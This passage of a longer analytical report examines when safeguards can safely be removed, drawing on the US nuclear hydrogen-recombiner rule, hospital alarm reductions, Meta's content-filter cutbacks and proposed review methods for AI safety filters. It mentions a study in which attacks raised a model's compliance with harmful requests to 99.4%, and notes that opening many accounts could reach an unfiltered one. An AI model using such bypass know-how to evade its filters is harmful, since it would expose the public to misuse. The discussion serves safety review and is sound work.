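A tsunami struck Fukushima on 11 March 2011, and over the next few days hydrogen explosions wrecked three reactor buildings. Later that month, Wald (2011) reported in *U.S. Dropped Nuclear Rule Meant to Avert Hydrogen Explosions* that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had let US reactors phase out equipment that removed hydrogen. Paul Blanch, a nuclear safety critic who had helped to install recombiners at a plant in Connecticut, said the commission had "gutted the rule" to save the industry money. *No There There in NYT Story* (2011), a post on the industry's blog, NEI Nuclear Notes, dismissed the article.

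Anyone who signed the 2003 decision must have found this uncomfortable, although the accident happened in another country and the American recombiners played no part in it. Engineers fear this kind of blame when they remove a safeguard. The commissioners were better able than most to defend their decision, because they could point to a published analysis.

The recombiners that the commission dropped were small devices inside the containment, and they almost certainly wouldn't have prevented explosions like those at Fukushima. The National Research Council's *Hydrogen Control in Severe Accidents* (2014) explains that Fukushima's containments were filled with inert nitrogen, as American ones of the same type are. But a melting core can produce almost three times as much hydrogen as there is nitrogen in the containment. When the containments leaked, the hydrogen escaped into the surrounding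 buildings, mixed with air and exploded.

In response to the accident, the commission ordered the 31 US reactors with Mark I and Mark II containments to install or improve vents that release pressure before the containment fails. In 2013 it strengthened the order to require that the vents work even after the core has melted, according to POWER's *NRC Orders Venting Systems Improvements, Probes Foreign Ownership*.

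In October 2011 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, petitioned for stricter hydrogen controls at nearly every type of nuclear plant. Its *U.S. Nuclear Safety Regulators Ignore Severe Accident Hydrogen Explosion Risks* (2014) announced a report arguing that American reactors still weren't protected against explosions like Fukushima's.

In 2015 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's advisory committee, which had supported the 2003 change, warned that hydrogen might leak through damaged seals while the pressure was still too low for operators to open the vents. The commission's staff answered in *Closure of Tier 3 Recommendations 5.2 and 6* that plants would also pump in water, which should keep the seals cool enough to hold. The staff admitted that modern recombiners, like those in some other countries, could help if the new equipment failed, but thought the benefit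 too small to require them.

That answer is reasonable if the pumping works, but the advisers were asking about accidents in which equipment fails. I think this is the real disagreement. Neither side needed to defend the old recombiners to argue about whether American plants should have larger ones.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected the petition in *Measurement and Control of Combustible Gas Generation and Dispersal* (2020), nine years after receiving it. The commission said that it had already examined the issues and that stricter rules wouldn't make existing reactors substantially safer.

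US nuclear law helps explain the outcome. To impose a new requirement on an existing reactor, the commission generally has to show that the requirement would substantially improve safety and justify its cost, unless it is needed to protect the public adequately. To relax a requirement, the commission has to show that the public would still be adequately protected and that the savings are large enough to justify the change. Few of the hospitals, building firms and AI companies described earlier have to pass a comparable test before they add a safeguard.

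### Revising all the rules at once

On 23 May 2025 President Trump ordered a far larger change, a "wholesale revision" of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's regulations and guidance. His order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, gave the commission nine months to propose new rules and 18 months to finish them, a deadline that passed on 23 November 2026. It also set an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors and required the commission to reconsider the assumption that any dose of radiation, however small, carries some risk.

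Supporters argue that excessive caution can also kill people, because a country that doesn't build reactors due to strict rules may burn more coal and gas. According to the order, only two of the reactors the commission has authorised since 1978 have entered commercial operation. Supporters can also cite the recombiners, a single device that took almost four years to remove even though it had little safety value, the industry wanted it gone, and the commission's own research supported removal. At that rate, a regulator with hundreds of old requirements would never get through them all.

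Opponents object that the president set the deadline before anyone had done the analysis. They also worry that White House pressure will make the commission less independent, and that staff who have to rewrite everything at once will examine each rule less carefully. Outsiders will also struggle. The recombiner rule alone drew about 43 comments, and the commission answered them in detail and sometimes changed the text. A citizens' group with two engineers can't comment on dozens of rules in the same few months.

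A bulk revision also calls for care because the case for relaxing one rule can depend on other rules staying in place, as it did in the recombiner analysis. The commission found that plants with small containments could do without recombiners if they kept the nitrogen, and that other plants could do without them if they kept the igniters. Suppose one team proposes to relax the rule on nitrogen and another the rule on vents, each assuming that the other safeguard will stay. Both analyses could be correct and the combined change could still be dangerous. To revise many rules together safely, the commission would have to analyse the plant as it would be after all the changes, which is much harder than checking each rule in turn and difficult to finish by a fixed date.

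## Switching off alerts and filters in hospitals and at Meta

Hospitals and social networks can measure some of the effects of removing a safeguard soon after they switch it off, because a heart monitor can sound hundreds of times a day and Facebook's filters remove huge numbers of posts. A regulator that removes a safeguard from nuclear plants may wait decades for an accident that shows whether the safeguard was needed.

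### Alert fatigue

When most warnings are false, people stop reading them. *Reducing Alert Fatigue by Sharing Low-Level Alerts With Patients* defines *alert fatigue* as the state of mind that results when alerts take too much time and mental energy. Clinicians may then ignore relevant alerts along with irrelevant ones.

Hospitals' electronic records warn doctors about drugs that interact badly, overdue vaccinations and changing test results, but earlier research found that clinicians override between 49% and 96% of such alerts. Heart monitors also produce many alarms that don't lead to a change in treatment. For low-risk patients admitted with chest pain, monitoring produced an average of 4.7 alarms an hour but changed the treatment of only one patient in 500, according to research cited in *Indication‐specific event rates among hospitalized patients undergoing continuous cardiac monitoring*.

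Alert fatigue means that adding one warning can make the others less useful. Suppose a ward has 100 alarms a day, ten of them real, and nurses respond in time to 80%. They catch eight emergencies. The hospital then adds an alarm that detects one more emergency a day but also goes off falsely 100 times. If the nurses, with twice as many alarms to answer, respond in time to only 65%, they catch about seven of the eleven emergencies, so the ward is less safe even though the new alarm works as designed.

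These numbers are invented, but they show how a redundant layer can make the other layers miss more when all the layers depend on the same person's attention. The earlier arithmetic left out this effect and counted only the money a redundant layer could waste and the harmless requests it could block.

### Vanderbilt's Clickbusters

In early 2020, Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville had 419 alerts in its electronic records. They fired 488,425 times a week, and staff accepted 1.5% of them. Staff accepted only 9.1% of the 42,982 that interrupted the user.

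That March the hospital began Clickbusters, a programme in which volunteers, mostly clinicians trained to customise the software, reviewed alerts. *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support* (McCoy, Russo and colleagues, 2022) describes the programme. The organisers gave each group of related alerts a burden score: the number of times the alerts fired plus ten times the number of interruptions that users overrode. The flu vaccination alerts fired 39,740 times a week, with 6,681 overridden interruptions, so they scored 106,550, and ten groups scored higher.

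The review had ten steps. Volunteers first worked out when an alert fired, how often people accepted it, and why somebody had built it. They looked at cases where users had overridden it, contacted the people who saw it most, and checked the medical evidence. Then they considered whether the alert should exist and, if so, how to improve it. They discussed the change with the affected departments, made it in a development copy of the software, tested it, released it, and monitored the results.

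The programme's sponsors, not the volunteers, decided on each change to an alert or passed it to a clinical committee, according to VUMC News (2022). Volunteers earned points for each stage they completed, with the most for evaluating the result. The winner of each round got a "golden mouse" trophy and a $250 gift card.

In two rounds of about three months, 24 volunteers reviewed 84 alerts. They left 32 unchanged, modified 42 and switched off ten. This eliminated 71,227 firings a week, or about 15%. (VUMC News says these were all interruptive alerts, but the hospital had fewer than 43,000 of those a week to begin with.)

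More than half of the reduction came from removing one unnecessary alert about managing chronic illness, which fired 40,813 times a week. A primary care doctor with no certification in building alerts removed it. The hospital's informatics team normally reviews every alert once or twice a year, so regular reviews don't guarantee that anyone will remove even an alert that fires very often.

It is hard to say why that alert had lasted. Clickbusters gave people a reason to look for bad alerts, a prize for finding them and someone else to approve the change, so it could have worked whether staff had never thought of removing alerts or had been reluctant to suggest it. Reviewers judged that more than a third of the alerts needed no change, so some were probably there for good reason.

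The first round coincided with the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, which changed what the hospital was doing, so McCoy and colleagues adjusted their count using the alerts that nobody had modified. If those alerts fired 20% less often after a round, the researchers credited the programme with only 80% of the drop in the modified ones.

The tenth step is for volunteers to watch related measures of the quality of care, but the paper reports no results for patients. It shows that a hospital can cut its alerts quickly, but not whether doing so helped or harmed patients. It also doesn't report how many of the eliminated alert firings had interrupted anyone. Switching off a message that doctors were already scrolling past might save them very little attention.

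### Heart monitors in Boston

Boston Medical Center checked for harm when it reduced its heart-monitor alarms, as Deborah Whalen and colleagues reported in 2014. The hospital set up a task force in October 2011, after patients elsewhere were harmed in events involving alarms. It began with a cardiology unit that, according to America's Essential Hospitals' *Sorting Sounds* (2014), had 28 monitored patients and more than 12,500 audible alarms a day, or about one every seven seconds.

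The task force surveyed staff about the noise and worked with clinicians to identify which alarms mattered. It silenced the rest and required staff to respond to every alarm that remained. It also raised some alarms to "crisis" level, which demands immediate action. Nurses adjusted the settings for individual patients.

Weekly audible alarms fell 89%, from 87,823 to 9,967 (Medical Xpress, 2014). About three-quarters of the reduction came from changing the limits for fast and slow heart rates, which cut those alarms from 62,793 a week to 3,970. An alarm still sounded about once a minute on the unit. According to PatientCareLink's *Boston Medical Center Tackles Alarm Fatigue and Noise*, the share of nurses who found the noise acceptable rose from zero to 64%, and staff said they responded better to the remaining alarms.

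Staff checked incident reports every day during the six-week pilot and found none involving the heart alarms, but six weeks on one unit is a small test. If the quieter monitors had caused one serious incident a year there, the hospital would have had an 89% chance of seeing none during the pilot. An incident could also have been missed if nobody noticed that a silenced alarm would have helped.

America's Essential Hospitals says there were still no such reports after the project, which is more reassuring, though it doesn't say how long the hospital kept looking.

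### What a before-and-after comparison can show

The Boston project compared a unit with itself at an earlier date, so the difference could include the effect of anything else that changed, such as the patients or the staff's awareness that somebody was counting. Hospitals also tend to act when a problem is unusually bad, and such problems often improve a little even if nothing is done.

None of this could plausibly explain an 89% fall in alarms, because the task force changed the settings that produced them, but it matters much more for claims about satisfaction and safety. Boston later ran similar projects in all ten of its medical and surgical inpatient units. A hospital doing that could learn more by randomly choosing which units start first and comparing them with the units still waiting.

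Successful projects are also more likely to become famous, and Boston's won a national award. *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient to Improve Alarm Fatigue in an Intensive Care Unit* describes a less successful project. New default settings cut the targeted alarms by 24%, but neither the settings nor a training session improved nurses' alarm fatigue or their attitudes to alarms. Perhaps 24% was too little for busy nurses to notice. The team had also tightened the limit for one type of abnormal heartbeat, and those alarms rose by 65%.

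Clinicians want to keep some alerts that are usually wrong. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* reports interviews at Brigham and Women's Hospital, also in Boston, in which one clinician said that false alarms were tolerable for more serious dangers. Another doubted that the alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, had ever helped them catch a new case. Sepsis is so serious that the alert might be worth keeping if it helps even a few patients, but a hospital would need to count how many it helps.

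### Meta switches off some of its filters

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced a much larger removal on 7 January 2025. It would stop automatically searching for less severe violations of its rules, such as bullying, and would usually wait for a user to report them. Its automated systems would focus on illegal and very serious content, including terrorism, child sexual exploitation, drugs, fraud and scams, according to Fortune (2025).

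Meta's main argument was that its filters blocked too much content by mistake. In December 2024 it was removing millions of items a day, and it estimated that one or two in every ten removals may have been mistakes, not counting removals during large spam attacks. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company audited its automated systems and turned off the ones that made too many mistakes while it worked on improving them. It raised the confidence level that others had to reach before removing anything. Even as it simplified its systems, it added extra layers of review in some cases.

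Meta kept more protection for teenagers. It continued to search for the most serious content and to hide bullying and other harmful content from them without waiting for a report.

Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta known for his work on harassment, told reporters that switching off filters worried him more than the end of the company's fact-checking programme, which was getting most of the attention. He was right to worry about relying on reports, because a filter can catch a threat before anybody sees it, while a report usually comes from someone who has already read it. A post encouraging self-harm may also reach only people who don't want to report it.

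### Mistakes and prevalence since the change

For each kind of forbidden content, Meta publishes an estimate of its *prevalence*, the share of all views that go to it. The table gives the estimates for violent and graphic content on Facebook, with Meta's explanations.

| Period | Mistaken removals | Prevalence of violent content on Facebook | Meta's explanation for the change in prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
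| Late 2024 | 10–20% of removals | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Early 2025 | US mistakes halved | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and efforts to reduce mistakes |
| Spring 2025 | US mistakes down by over 75% | Increased | Changes made to reduce mistakes |
| Summer 2025 | Under 10% of removals worldwide | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and procedures for reviewers |
| Late 2025 | Similar, except during a brief bug | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automatic detection |
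| Spring 2026 | About 9% of removals worldwide | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The worldwide mistake figures are for Facebook. On Instagram, mistakes fell from just under 13% of removals in summer 2025 to about 8% in spring 2026.

A company that removes less content will also make fewer mistaken removals, so the drop of more than 75% in Meta's mistakes in the United States may not all reflect better accuracy. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* reports that Meta halved the amount of harmful content it removed automatically. If the filters' error rate had stayed the same, that alone would have halved their mistakes.

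Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) therefore gives a more useful measure, *precision*, the share of removals that are correct. It was just over 90% on Facebook, compared with between 80% and 90% in the estimate for December 2024. The two estimates may not be strictly comparable, but they suggest that the filters became somewhat more accurate, not four times as accurate.

Precision also doesn't measure how many posts a filter misses. A filter that removed one obvious beheading video a year and nothing else would have perfect precision. The figure for removed posts also doesn't show how often Meta wrongly closes whole accounts. Constantin reported in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (July 2026) that the company's AI was deleting accounts by mistake and that users could often appeal only to more AI.

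Violent content became about three times as prevalent between late 2024 and spring 2026, but switching off filters probably didn't cause all of the increase. Reviewers estimate prevalence by labelling samples of content, and better training can make them find more violations in the same posts. This had already happened in 2024, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024). Wars and shootings also increase the number of violent videos.

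The best evidence that the filters had been protecting people comes from Meta. In August 2025, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) acknowledged that violent content had increased on Facebook because of the changes to reduce mistakes, and said the company had since taken steps against it. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributed a fall of about a fifth in such content in late 2025 to adjustments in automatic detection. Meta had an interest in saying that its changes did no harm, so its admission of the increase is especially credible.

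The measured prevalence of bullying changed less. On Facebook it rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08% in early 2025, which Meta attributed to a burst of sharing in March. It rose again that summer, largely because of the changes to reviewing, and Meta's later summaries don't list it among the categories that changed. But the measure includes only bullying that reviewers can recognise without much context, according to the bullying page of Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, so it wouldn't include a classmate's private joke about someone's dead brother.

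Meta has also been replacing some of its older filters with large language models. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) credits these models with cutting the prevalence of nudity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% in the first half of 2026. In March, Meta said it would also use AI to help measure prevalence, starting with its next reports. This could make the estimates more consistent, but it risks common-cause failure. If the model that measures violations misses the same ones as the model that removes them, the estimates will be too low where the filters are worst.

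### Rules and filters changed together

Meta loosened its rules on hateful conduct while it cut back its filters. This makes the effect of either change very hard to measure, because prevalence includes only content that the current rules forbid.

Suppose people would see 100 insults in every 100,000 views without a filter. The old rules forbid all of them, and a filter removes 40, leaving 60, a prevalence of 0.06%. The company then turns off the filter and permits half of the insults. People now see all 100, two-thirds more than before, but prevalence falls to 0.05% because only 50 break the new rules.

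The figures for mistakes have a similar problem. When a company permits something it used to ban, its filters have one fewer rule to misapply, but the company also has to find the places where it still enforces the old rule. In December 2025 Meta said it would keep reviewing banned accounts, partly to make sure it wasn't enforcing policies that no longer existed.

Meta could separate the effects of the filter and rule changes by asking reviewers to label the same sample of posts under both the old and new rules. It could also have changed the filters a few months before the rules.

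SMEX, a digital rights group, warned that Meta's small reported increases could hide much larger ones. Its suspicion was justified, because the looser rules could hide an increase even if reviewers labelled every post perfectly. SMEX's reason was that weaker enforcement detects fewer violations, but this doesn't quite apply to prevalence, because reviewers label samples whether or not a filter has flagged anything in them.

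The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tried to measure abuse without relying on Meta's figures. It analysed nearly 8 million Facebook comments directed at members of Congress and compared the six months before the change with the six months after. Targeted hate rose from 6,900 comments to more than 30,000, and bullying and harassment from 15,700 to 39,900, according to Ynetnews.

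Meta replied that the prevalence of hateful conduct "did not increase throughout 2025", according to The Star's *Watchdog* (2026). Both claims could be true, because comments on politicians' pages are a tiny part of Facebook and Meta had narrowed its definition of hateful conduct. But the campaigners compared comments before and after the change, and the six months after it included the start of a new presidency. A count of abusive comments can rise because people are angrier or comment more. The same count on a platform that hadn't changed its filters would help to show how much of the increase was due to Meta.

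The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) judged the two changes separately. It strongly condemned the looser rules, which permit more abuse of LGBTQ people, but thought that relying less on automated systems and adding staff to hear appeals would be good "in theory". Judging them separately is sensible because a company can enforce a strict rule with fewer filters or a loose one with many.

The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions about content, objected mainly to the process. In *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms*, it said that Meta had announced the changes "hastily", outside its regular procedure, and had not said publicly whether it first examined the effects on human rights. The Board asked Meta to identify and address any harm. By then the changes were in force, so nobody could take new baseline measurements.

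### Why removal was easier in the hospitals

| | Vanderbilt | Boston | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who measured the results | The programme's own team | The hospital | Mainly Meta, with some outside studies |
| Who would bear the harm | Patients | Patients | Users, especially targets of abuse |
| Could staff reverse the change? | Yes, from saved versions | Yes, by resetting the monitors | The filters, yes, but not abuse people had already seen |
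| Was anyone trying to exploit it? | No | No | Yes |

Each organisation judged its own removal of safeguards, but the hospital staff were closer to the people who might be harmed. A Boston nurse who silenced an alarm was often in the same unit as the patient, while an engineer who turns off a bullying filter will probably never meet a teenager who gets the messages. The hospital accident reviews described earlier also at least started from a patient who was known to have been harmed.

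Removing a useless alarm can also make a hospital safer because it leaves nurses more attention for the other alarms. Removing an automatic filter usually doesn't have this benefit, since a filter that deletes posts by itself doesn't make the other filters less effective. Meta's closest equivalent is its use of language models to take harmless posts out of reviewers' queues, which gives reviewers more time for difficult cases. At an AI company, alert fatigue could affect the staff who read flagged conversations, or a user who has to approve an agent's actions 50 times a day. Removing a classifier that blocks requests automatically would reduce false blocks but not alert fatigue.

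Being able to reverse a change helps only if somebody notices the harm. Meta could restore some of its detection because violent content appeared in its samples within months. An AI company could switch a weapons filter back on in minutes, but it might not learn that it should until after an attack.

The Boston task force also didn't have to deal with people adapting to its changes. A patient's heart doesn't become more likely to fail because a nurse has changed the settings on a monitor, so the results of a pilot should hold up reasonably well if the patients stay similar. On Meta's platforms, people who want to harass someone can learn which filters are off and change what they post, and Meta had announced which violations it would stop looking for. The first few months after Meta switches off a filter may be the safest, because attackers haven't adapted yet.

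## Review practices that make removal an option

In 1929 the English writer G. K. Chesterton imagined a reformer who finds a fence across a road, sees no use for it and wants to clear it away. A wiser reformer refuses, but says he may allow it if the first can come back and explain what the fence is for. This principle, known as *Chesterton's fence*, is a good first test for anyone who wants to remove a safeguard.

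Strictly requiring a team to learn why a safeguard was added before removing it would make some safeguards permanent. The engineer who wrote a filter may have left the company, and nobody may have kept the incident report that prompted it. The safeguards the team understands least would then be the hardest to remove. A deadline helps because the team can spend, say, two weeks reading old records and asking former staff, then rely on tests of what the filter does now.

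A review needs to test what happens when a safeguard is removed, even when the records of why it was added are complete. The builders of Fermi 1 knew what the zirconium plates were for, and the reactor would have been safer without them. A safeguard can also gain a use that nobody planned. For example, a filter written to stop one jailbreak can turn out to be the only thing stopping another.

Monitoring a system for a few weeks may not reveal what a safeguard is for. The safeguard may prevent something that happens once in ten years, or it may have worked so well that attackers gave up, and they could return once it is removed.

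### How much a clean record proves

If a company removes a filter and sees no harm in the next n independent cases, it can be 95% confident that the true rate of harm is no higher than about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. If the true rate is p, the chance of n clean cases in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After three million clean cases, the limit is about one in a million.

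Drug companies apply the rule to side effects that no trial participant suffered, and regulators expect them to, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. The limit is the worst case compatible with the data, as *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* explains to surgeons whose patients have had no complications so far. Even a limit of one in a million is not very comforting for a large AI company, because a chatbot that answers a billion requests a day could do harm 1,000 times a day without exceeding it.

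The rule also works only if somebody would notice the harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied and for how long. If a company detects only one harmful answer in ten, the upper limit after three million apparently clean cases is ten in a million.

Cases from the same person aren't independent. Anthropic's contractors produced 133 million exchanges while the filters were off, but someone with no interest in weapons in their first exchange probably still has none in their thousandth. Counting the 50,000 people instead of the exchanges gives a limit of about one person in 17,000, which holds only if the review missed nobody.

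The rule fails altogether against attackers who adapt, because it assumes that future cases will resemble past ones. Someone who finds a request that works can repeat it and share it, so the rate of harm can go from almost nothing to almost 100% in a day. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, found that the Chinese model complied with 0.3% of harmful requests when they asked directly and with up to 99.4% when they attacked it. Testing it with millions of direct requests would have given a precise estimate of the first rate without revealing the second.

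A company worried about attackers needs testers who know the safeguard is off and try to break the system without it. If they fail, that is better evidence that the safeguard can be removed than a month without incidents, though the strength of the evidence depends on the testers' skill and how long they tried.

### Asking the question

Teams in several fields already use practices that could prompt removals or make them safer.

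| Practice | Status | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Required question about removal | Tested | Lego and grid puzzles |
| Named owner, purpose and expiry date | Expiry dates used; the full record proposed for AI safeguards | Laws |
| Link to a claim in a safety case | Used | Offshore oil platforms |
| Leave-one-out test | Used | Machine-learning research |
| Silent running before removal | Used for additions; proposed for removals | AI filters |
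| Staged removal with a way back | Used | Hospital monitors |
| Review of rarely used alerts | Used | Large software services |
| Retest with each new model | Used | Coding tools |
| One-in-one-out quota | Used | Government regulation |

Only the first has gone through controlled experiments, and those experiments didn't involve safety teams.

A *required question about removal* is one the team must answer in every incident review and periodic review: which safeguard could we remove, narrow or replace? It should work the same way as telling the Lego builders that removing pieces was free. Vanderbilt's Clickbusters reviewers also had to consider whether each alert should exist.

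Asking why a safeguard is still in use can be enough to make people consider removing it. In *Safety clutter and what to do about it* (2020), David Provan, one of the researchers who introduced the term "safety clutter", recalls asking a company why it still used a journey form like the one described earlier. The staff first defended the form, then admitted that they probably didn't need it any more.

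But people can answer a required question without thinking about it. Managers at a mine told Provan that their risk-assessment cards worked well because workers filled in hundreds a day. He and the managers read all the cards from one month, about 8,000, and found two that identified a hazard. The same worker had written both, on consecutive days, about a broken machine. On the third day the machine was still broken, and the worker ticked the boxes and did the job anyway.

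A review form that lets people write "none" probably won't lead to any removals. The form could instead require the team to name its weakest safeguard and say what evidence would justify removing it. Team members could answer anonymously in case they fear blame. The review could take place once a quarter, away from any incident, so that people aren't too busy to think about it.

### Owners, dates and claims

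Deciding whether to remove a safeguard is easier if each one has a record with a named owner, a purpose and an expiry date. The purpose has to be specific enough to test. A tester can work from "stops requests for ransomware that arrive in a foreign language" but not from "improves safety". Provan would also ask of every safety activity how anyone knows it is working and whether the people it affects agree. When he asked a safety department of about 150 people to rate some 25 of its own activities, more than half of the activities got a neutral score.

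Under a sunset clause, a law lapses on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. Automatic lapse would be reckless for a filter against weapons, because the filter could disappear while its owner was away. Its expiry date should instead trigger a review, and the filter should keep running until somebody decides, although a busy owner can simply renew it every year. A filter against mild rudeness can reasonably lapse by default, since the company can restore it if users complain. Exemptions from a safeguard also need owners and expiry dates, and they should lapse automatically.

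A *safety case* goes further by connecting the safeguards in a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of British offshore oil platforms have had to produce safety cases since the 1990s. An AI company might claim, for example, that its model gives no meaningful help to someone building a biological weapon. It would support this with smaller claims, such as that the model refuses direct requests and that a classifier catches most disguised ones. For each smaller claim, it would list the relevant safeguards and test results.

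A reviewer can then check the safety case for safeguards that support no claim, and for claims that no working safeguard supports. The safety case also records which decisions depend on one another. For example, an engineer who wants to remove a nuclear plant's igniters needs to know that the argument for removing its recombiners relied on the igniters.

Safety cases can also become cluttered, because a writer who wants to keep every filter can attach each one to a claim about "defence in depth". Stating how much protection each claim requires, such as a maximum miss rate in a specified test, helps prevent this. If three filters already meet that standard with some margin, the fourth needs another justification.

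### An invented leave-one-out test

Machine-learning researchers routinely remove one part of a system to see what it contributed, a practice called *ablation*. A leave-one-out test does the same to a safety stack. Suppose a company has four safeguards, A, B, C and D, and runs the same 10,000 attacks with all of them on, then with one off at a time.

| Safeguards on | Attacks that get through | Attacks only the missing one stops |
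|---|---|---|
| All four | 40 | – |
| All but A | 41 | 1 |
| All but B | 95 | 55 |
| All but C | 400 | 360 |
| All but D | 55 | 15 |

The stack also blocks 1,500 of every million harmless requests, and removing A would prevent 900 of those blocks, or 60%. A stops one attack in 10,000 that the other safeguards miss.

If one request in a thousand is an attack, as in the earlier arithmetic, A stops one extra attack in every ten million requests and wrongly blocks about 9,000 harmless ones. C stops about 360 extra attacks in the same traffic. Even if C caused all the remaining false blocks, it would block only about 17 harmless requests for each extra attack it stopped, so A is clearly the candidate for removal.

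The count of one extra miss is uncertain. If A stopped 4.7 extra attacks in every 10,000, a test of this size would still find one or none about 5% of the time. McGill University's *Confidence limits for the expectation of a Poisson random variable* gives 4.7 as the upper limit for a count of one, and three as the limit for a count of zero. At 4.7, removing A would raise the number of successful attacks by about 12% instead of 2.5%, and A would wrongly block about 1,900 harmless requests for each extra attack it stopped. The team should still remove A if the attacks are attempts to get insults out of the model, but it doesn't know enough yet to decide if they are attempts to get a recipe for nerve gas.

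The easiest next step is to read the one attack that only A stopped. The team should also run that attack several times, because a model can answer the same request differently and the extra miss may be due to chance. The team should then check whether the 10,000 attacks include the kind A was built for. If somebody added A to catch instructions hidden in documents, and every test attack came through the chat window, the test provides almost no evidence about A.

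The team should then switch off each of the six pairs of safeguards in turn, which takes six more runs. Suppose 300 attacks get through with both A and D off. Then A and D mostly stop the same attacks, which is why each looks nearly redundant when tested alone. The company could still drop A, but D would then be stopping 259 attacks that nothing else stops, up from 15. Removing D a year later based on the original table would be a serious mistake, so the team has to repeat the test after every removal.

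A larger test would reduce the uncertainty. If 100,000 attacks produced ten extra misses, the limit would fall from 4.7 to 1.7 in 10,000. But more attacks of the same kind wouldn't show how well the system stops new kinds that people invent, so red-teamers should also try to get past it with A off.

The team should also look at the false blocks. If 800 of the 900 are chemistry homework, narrowing A to exclude school chemistry might give most of the benefit of removing it while still catching the one attack it catches now.

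### Switching it off slowly

If safeguard A still looks unnecessary, the company can start by taking the requests that A blocked last month and checking how many of them the other three safeguards would have stopped. No user receives an answer during this check, so even a team guarding against weapons can do it.

Next it can run A silently, labelling requests without blocking them, as Anthropic did with a new filter before relying on it. Staff would read the requests that A flags but the others let through. At ten million requests a day, that would be about 9,000 harmless requests and one attack. A random sample of 500 would contain the attack only about 6% of the time, so staff need to start with the requests that look most dangerous.

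During silent running, real people receive the answers that A would have stopped. That is tolerable if the answers contain insults, but not if they help someone make a nerve agent. A company could let A keep blocking the requests it scores as most dangerous and run A silently on the rest.

*Staged removal* means switching the safeguard off for a small group first, as Boston Medical Center did when it silenced alarms on one unit. The company should decide beforehand what result would make it stop the removal and who can switch the safeguard back on without asking anyone. It also has to keep the old safeguard in working order until the last stage ends.

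Hospitals can randomly choose the first group to go without a safeguard, but this is risky for a company that faces attackers. If 1% of accounts have no filter, someone who opens 100 accounts has a 63% chance of getting at least one unfiltered account. Starting with verified customers avoids this problem, but a good result is then little evidence of what would happen with the public. Switching a filter back on prevents only future harmful answers, because nobody can take back one that a user has already copied.

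### Alerts that never fire

Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems* gives its site reliability engineers, who keep the company's services running, a rule for finding things to remove. Alerting rules and data collection that they rarely use, for example less than once a quarter on some teams, "should be up for removal", as should measurements that appear on no dashboard and trigger no alert. Engineers also ask whether each alert detects something urgent that nothing else detects, and whether other people are already being notified of the same problem.

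In Google's own example, the team running Bigtable, a database service, got so many email alerts and pages about slow requests that it often missed the problems that affected users. The team switched off the email alerts and temporarily relaxed its performance target, which gave engineers time to fix the underlying faults. Google reports that the service improved faster as a result, but it gives no figures and calls its philosophy of alerting "a bit aspirational".

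The rule about rare use suits an alert that takes up attention and warns of a slow website. Applying it literally to a filter against biological weapons would be dangerous, since the filter may fire rarely because hardly anybody asks for such weapons. The rule could also lead teams to remove a safeguard that works by deterrence, such as matching airline baggage to passengers.

When one of these safeguards has not fired for a long time, staff should run a drill by sending through an attack it ought to stop. If it doesn't fire, it is broken, and they should repair or replace it. If it does, they can use the leave-one-out test to check whether another layer would have stopped the same attack.

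### When the model changes

AI companies release a new model every few months, and each release is a natural occasion to review their safeguards. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* advises developers to "ask what you can stop doing" as its models improve. A *harness* is the software around a model that divides up its work, passes information between steps and checks the results.

In a 2026 engineering post, Anthropic described how one of its engineers simplified a harness for building whole applications. The harness used three agents: a planner that wrote the specification, a generator that wrote the code, and an evaluator that tried out the result and reported bugs. On one task, it cost more than 20 times as much as a single agent. It was still worth having, because the single agent had produced a video game in which the characters didn't respond to the controls.

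The engineer reasoned that every part of a harness "encodes an assumption" about something the model can't do, and that the assumption can go out of date. He first tried to simplify the harness by cutting a lot at once. The results got worse, and he couldn't tell which of the missing parts had mattered, so he started again and removed one part at a time.

Some parts of the harness turned out to be obsolete. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, tended to rush to finish its work when it thought it was running out of room in its context window, the text it can take in at once. The harness periodically started a fresh agent to avoid this. Opus 4.5 mostly didn't have the problem, so the engineer could remove the restarts. With Opus 4.6, the engineer also dropped the rule that made the generator work on one feature at a time.

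He kept the planner because the generator built simpler applications without it. He kept the evaluator too, but ran it once at the end instead of after every feature. The evaluator wasted money on tasks the new model could do reliably, but it still found real faults on harder ones, such as a record button in a music program that didn't record anything.

This is a good model for reviewing a stack, although the evidence is one engineer's judgement of a few applications. Anthropic also recommends adding parts when a new model makes more ambitious work possible, so the review can make the harness larger as well as smaller.

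A harness instruction that makes up for a model's carelessness may become unnecessary when the model gets more careful. But a safeguard such as a misuse filter protects against the intentions of some users, which a new model doesn't change. A more capable model may need a stronger filter, because an attacker could do more with it. A team reviewing its stack should therefore separate the safeguards that compensate for a model's weaknesses from those that prevent misuse of its capabilities.

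### Why quotas mislead

Some governments have tried to force removal with a quota. Under *one-in-one-out*, an agency that adds a rule has to remove another. President Trump ordered US agencies in 2017 to find two regulations to repeal for every new one, and in 2025 raised the number to ten.

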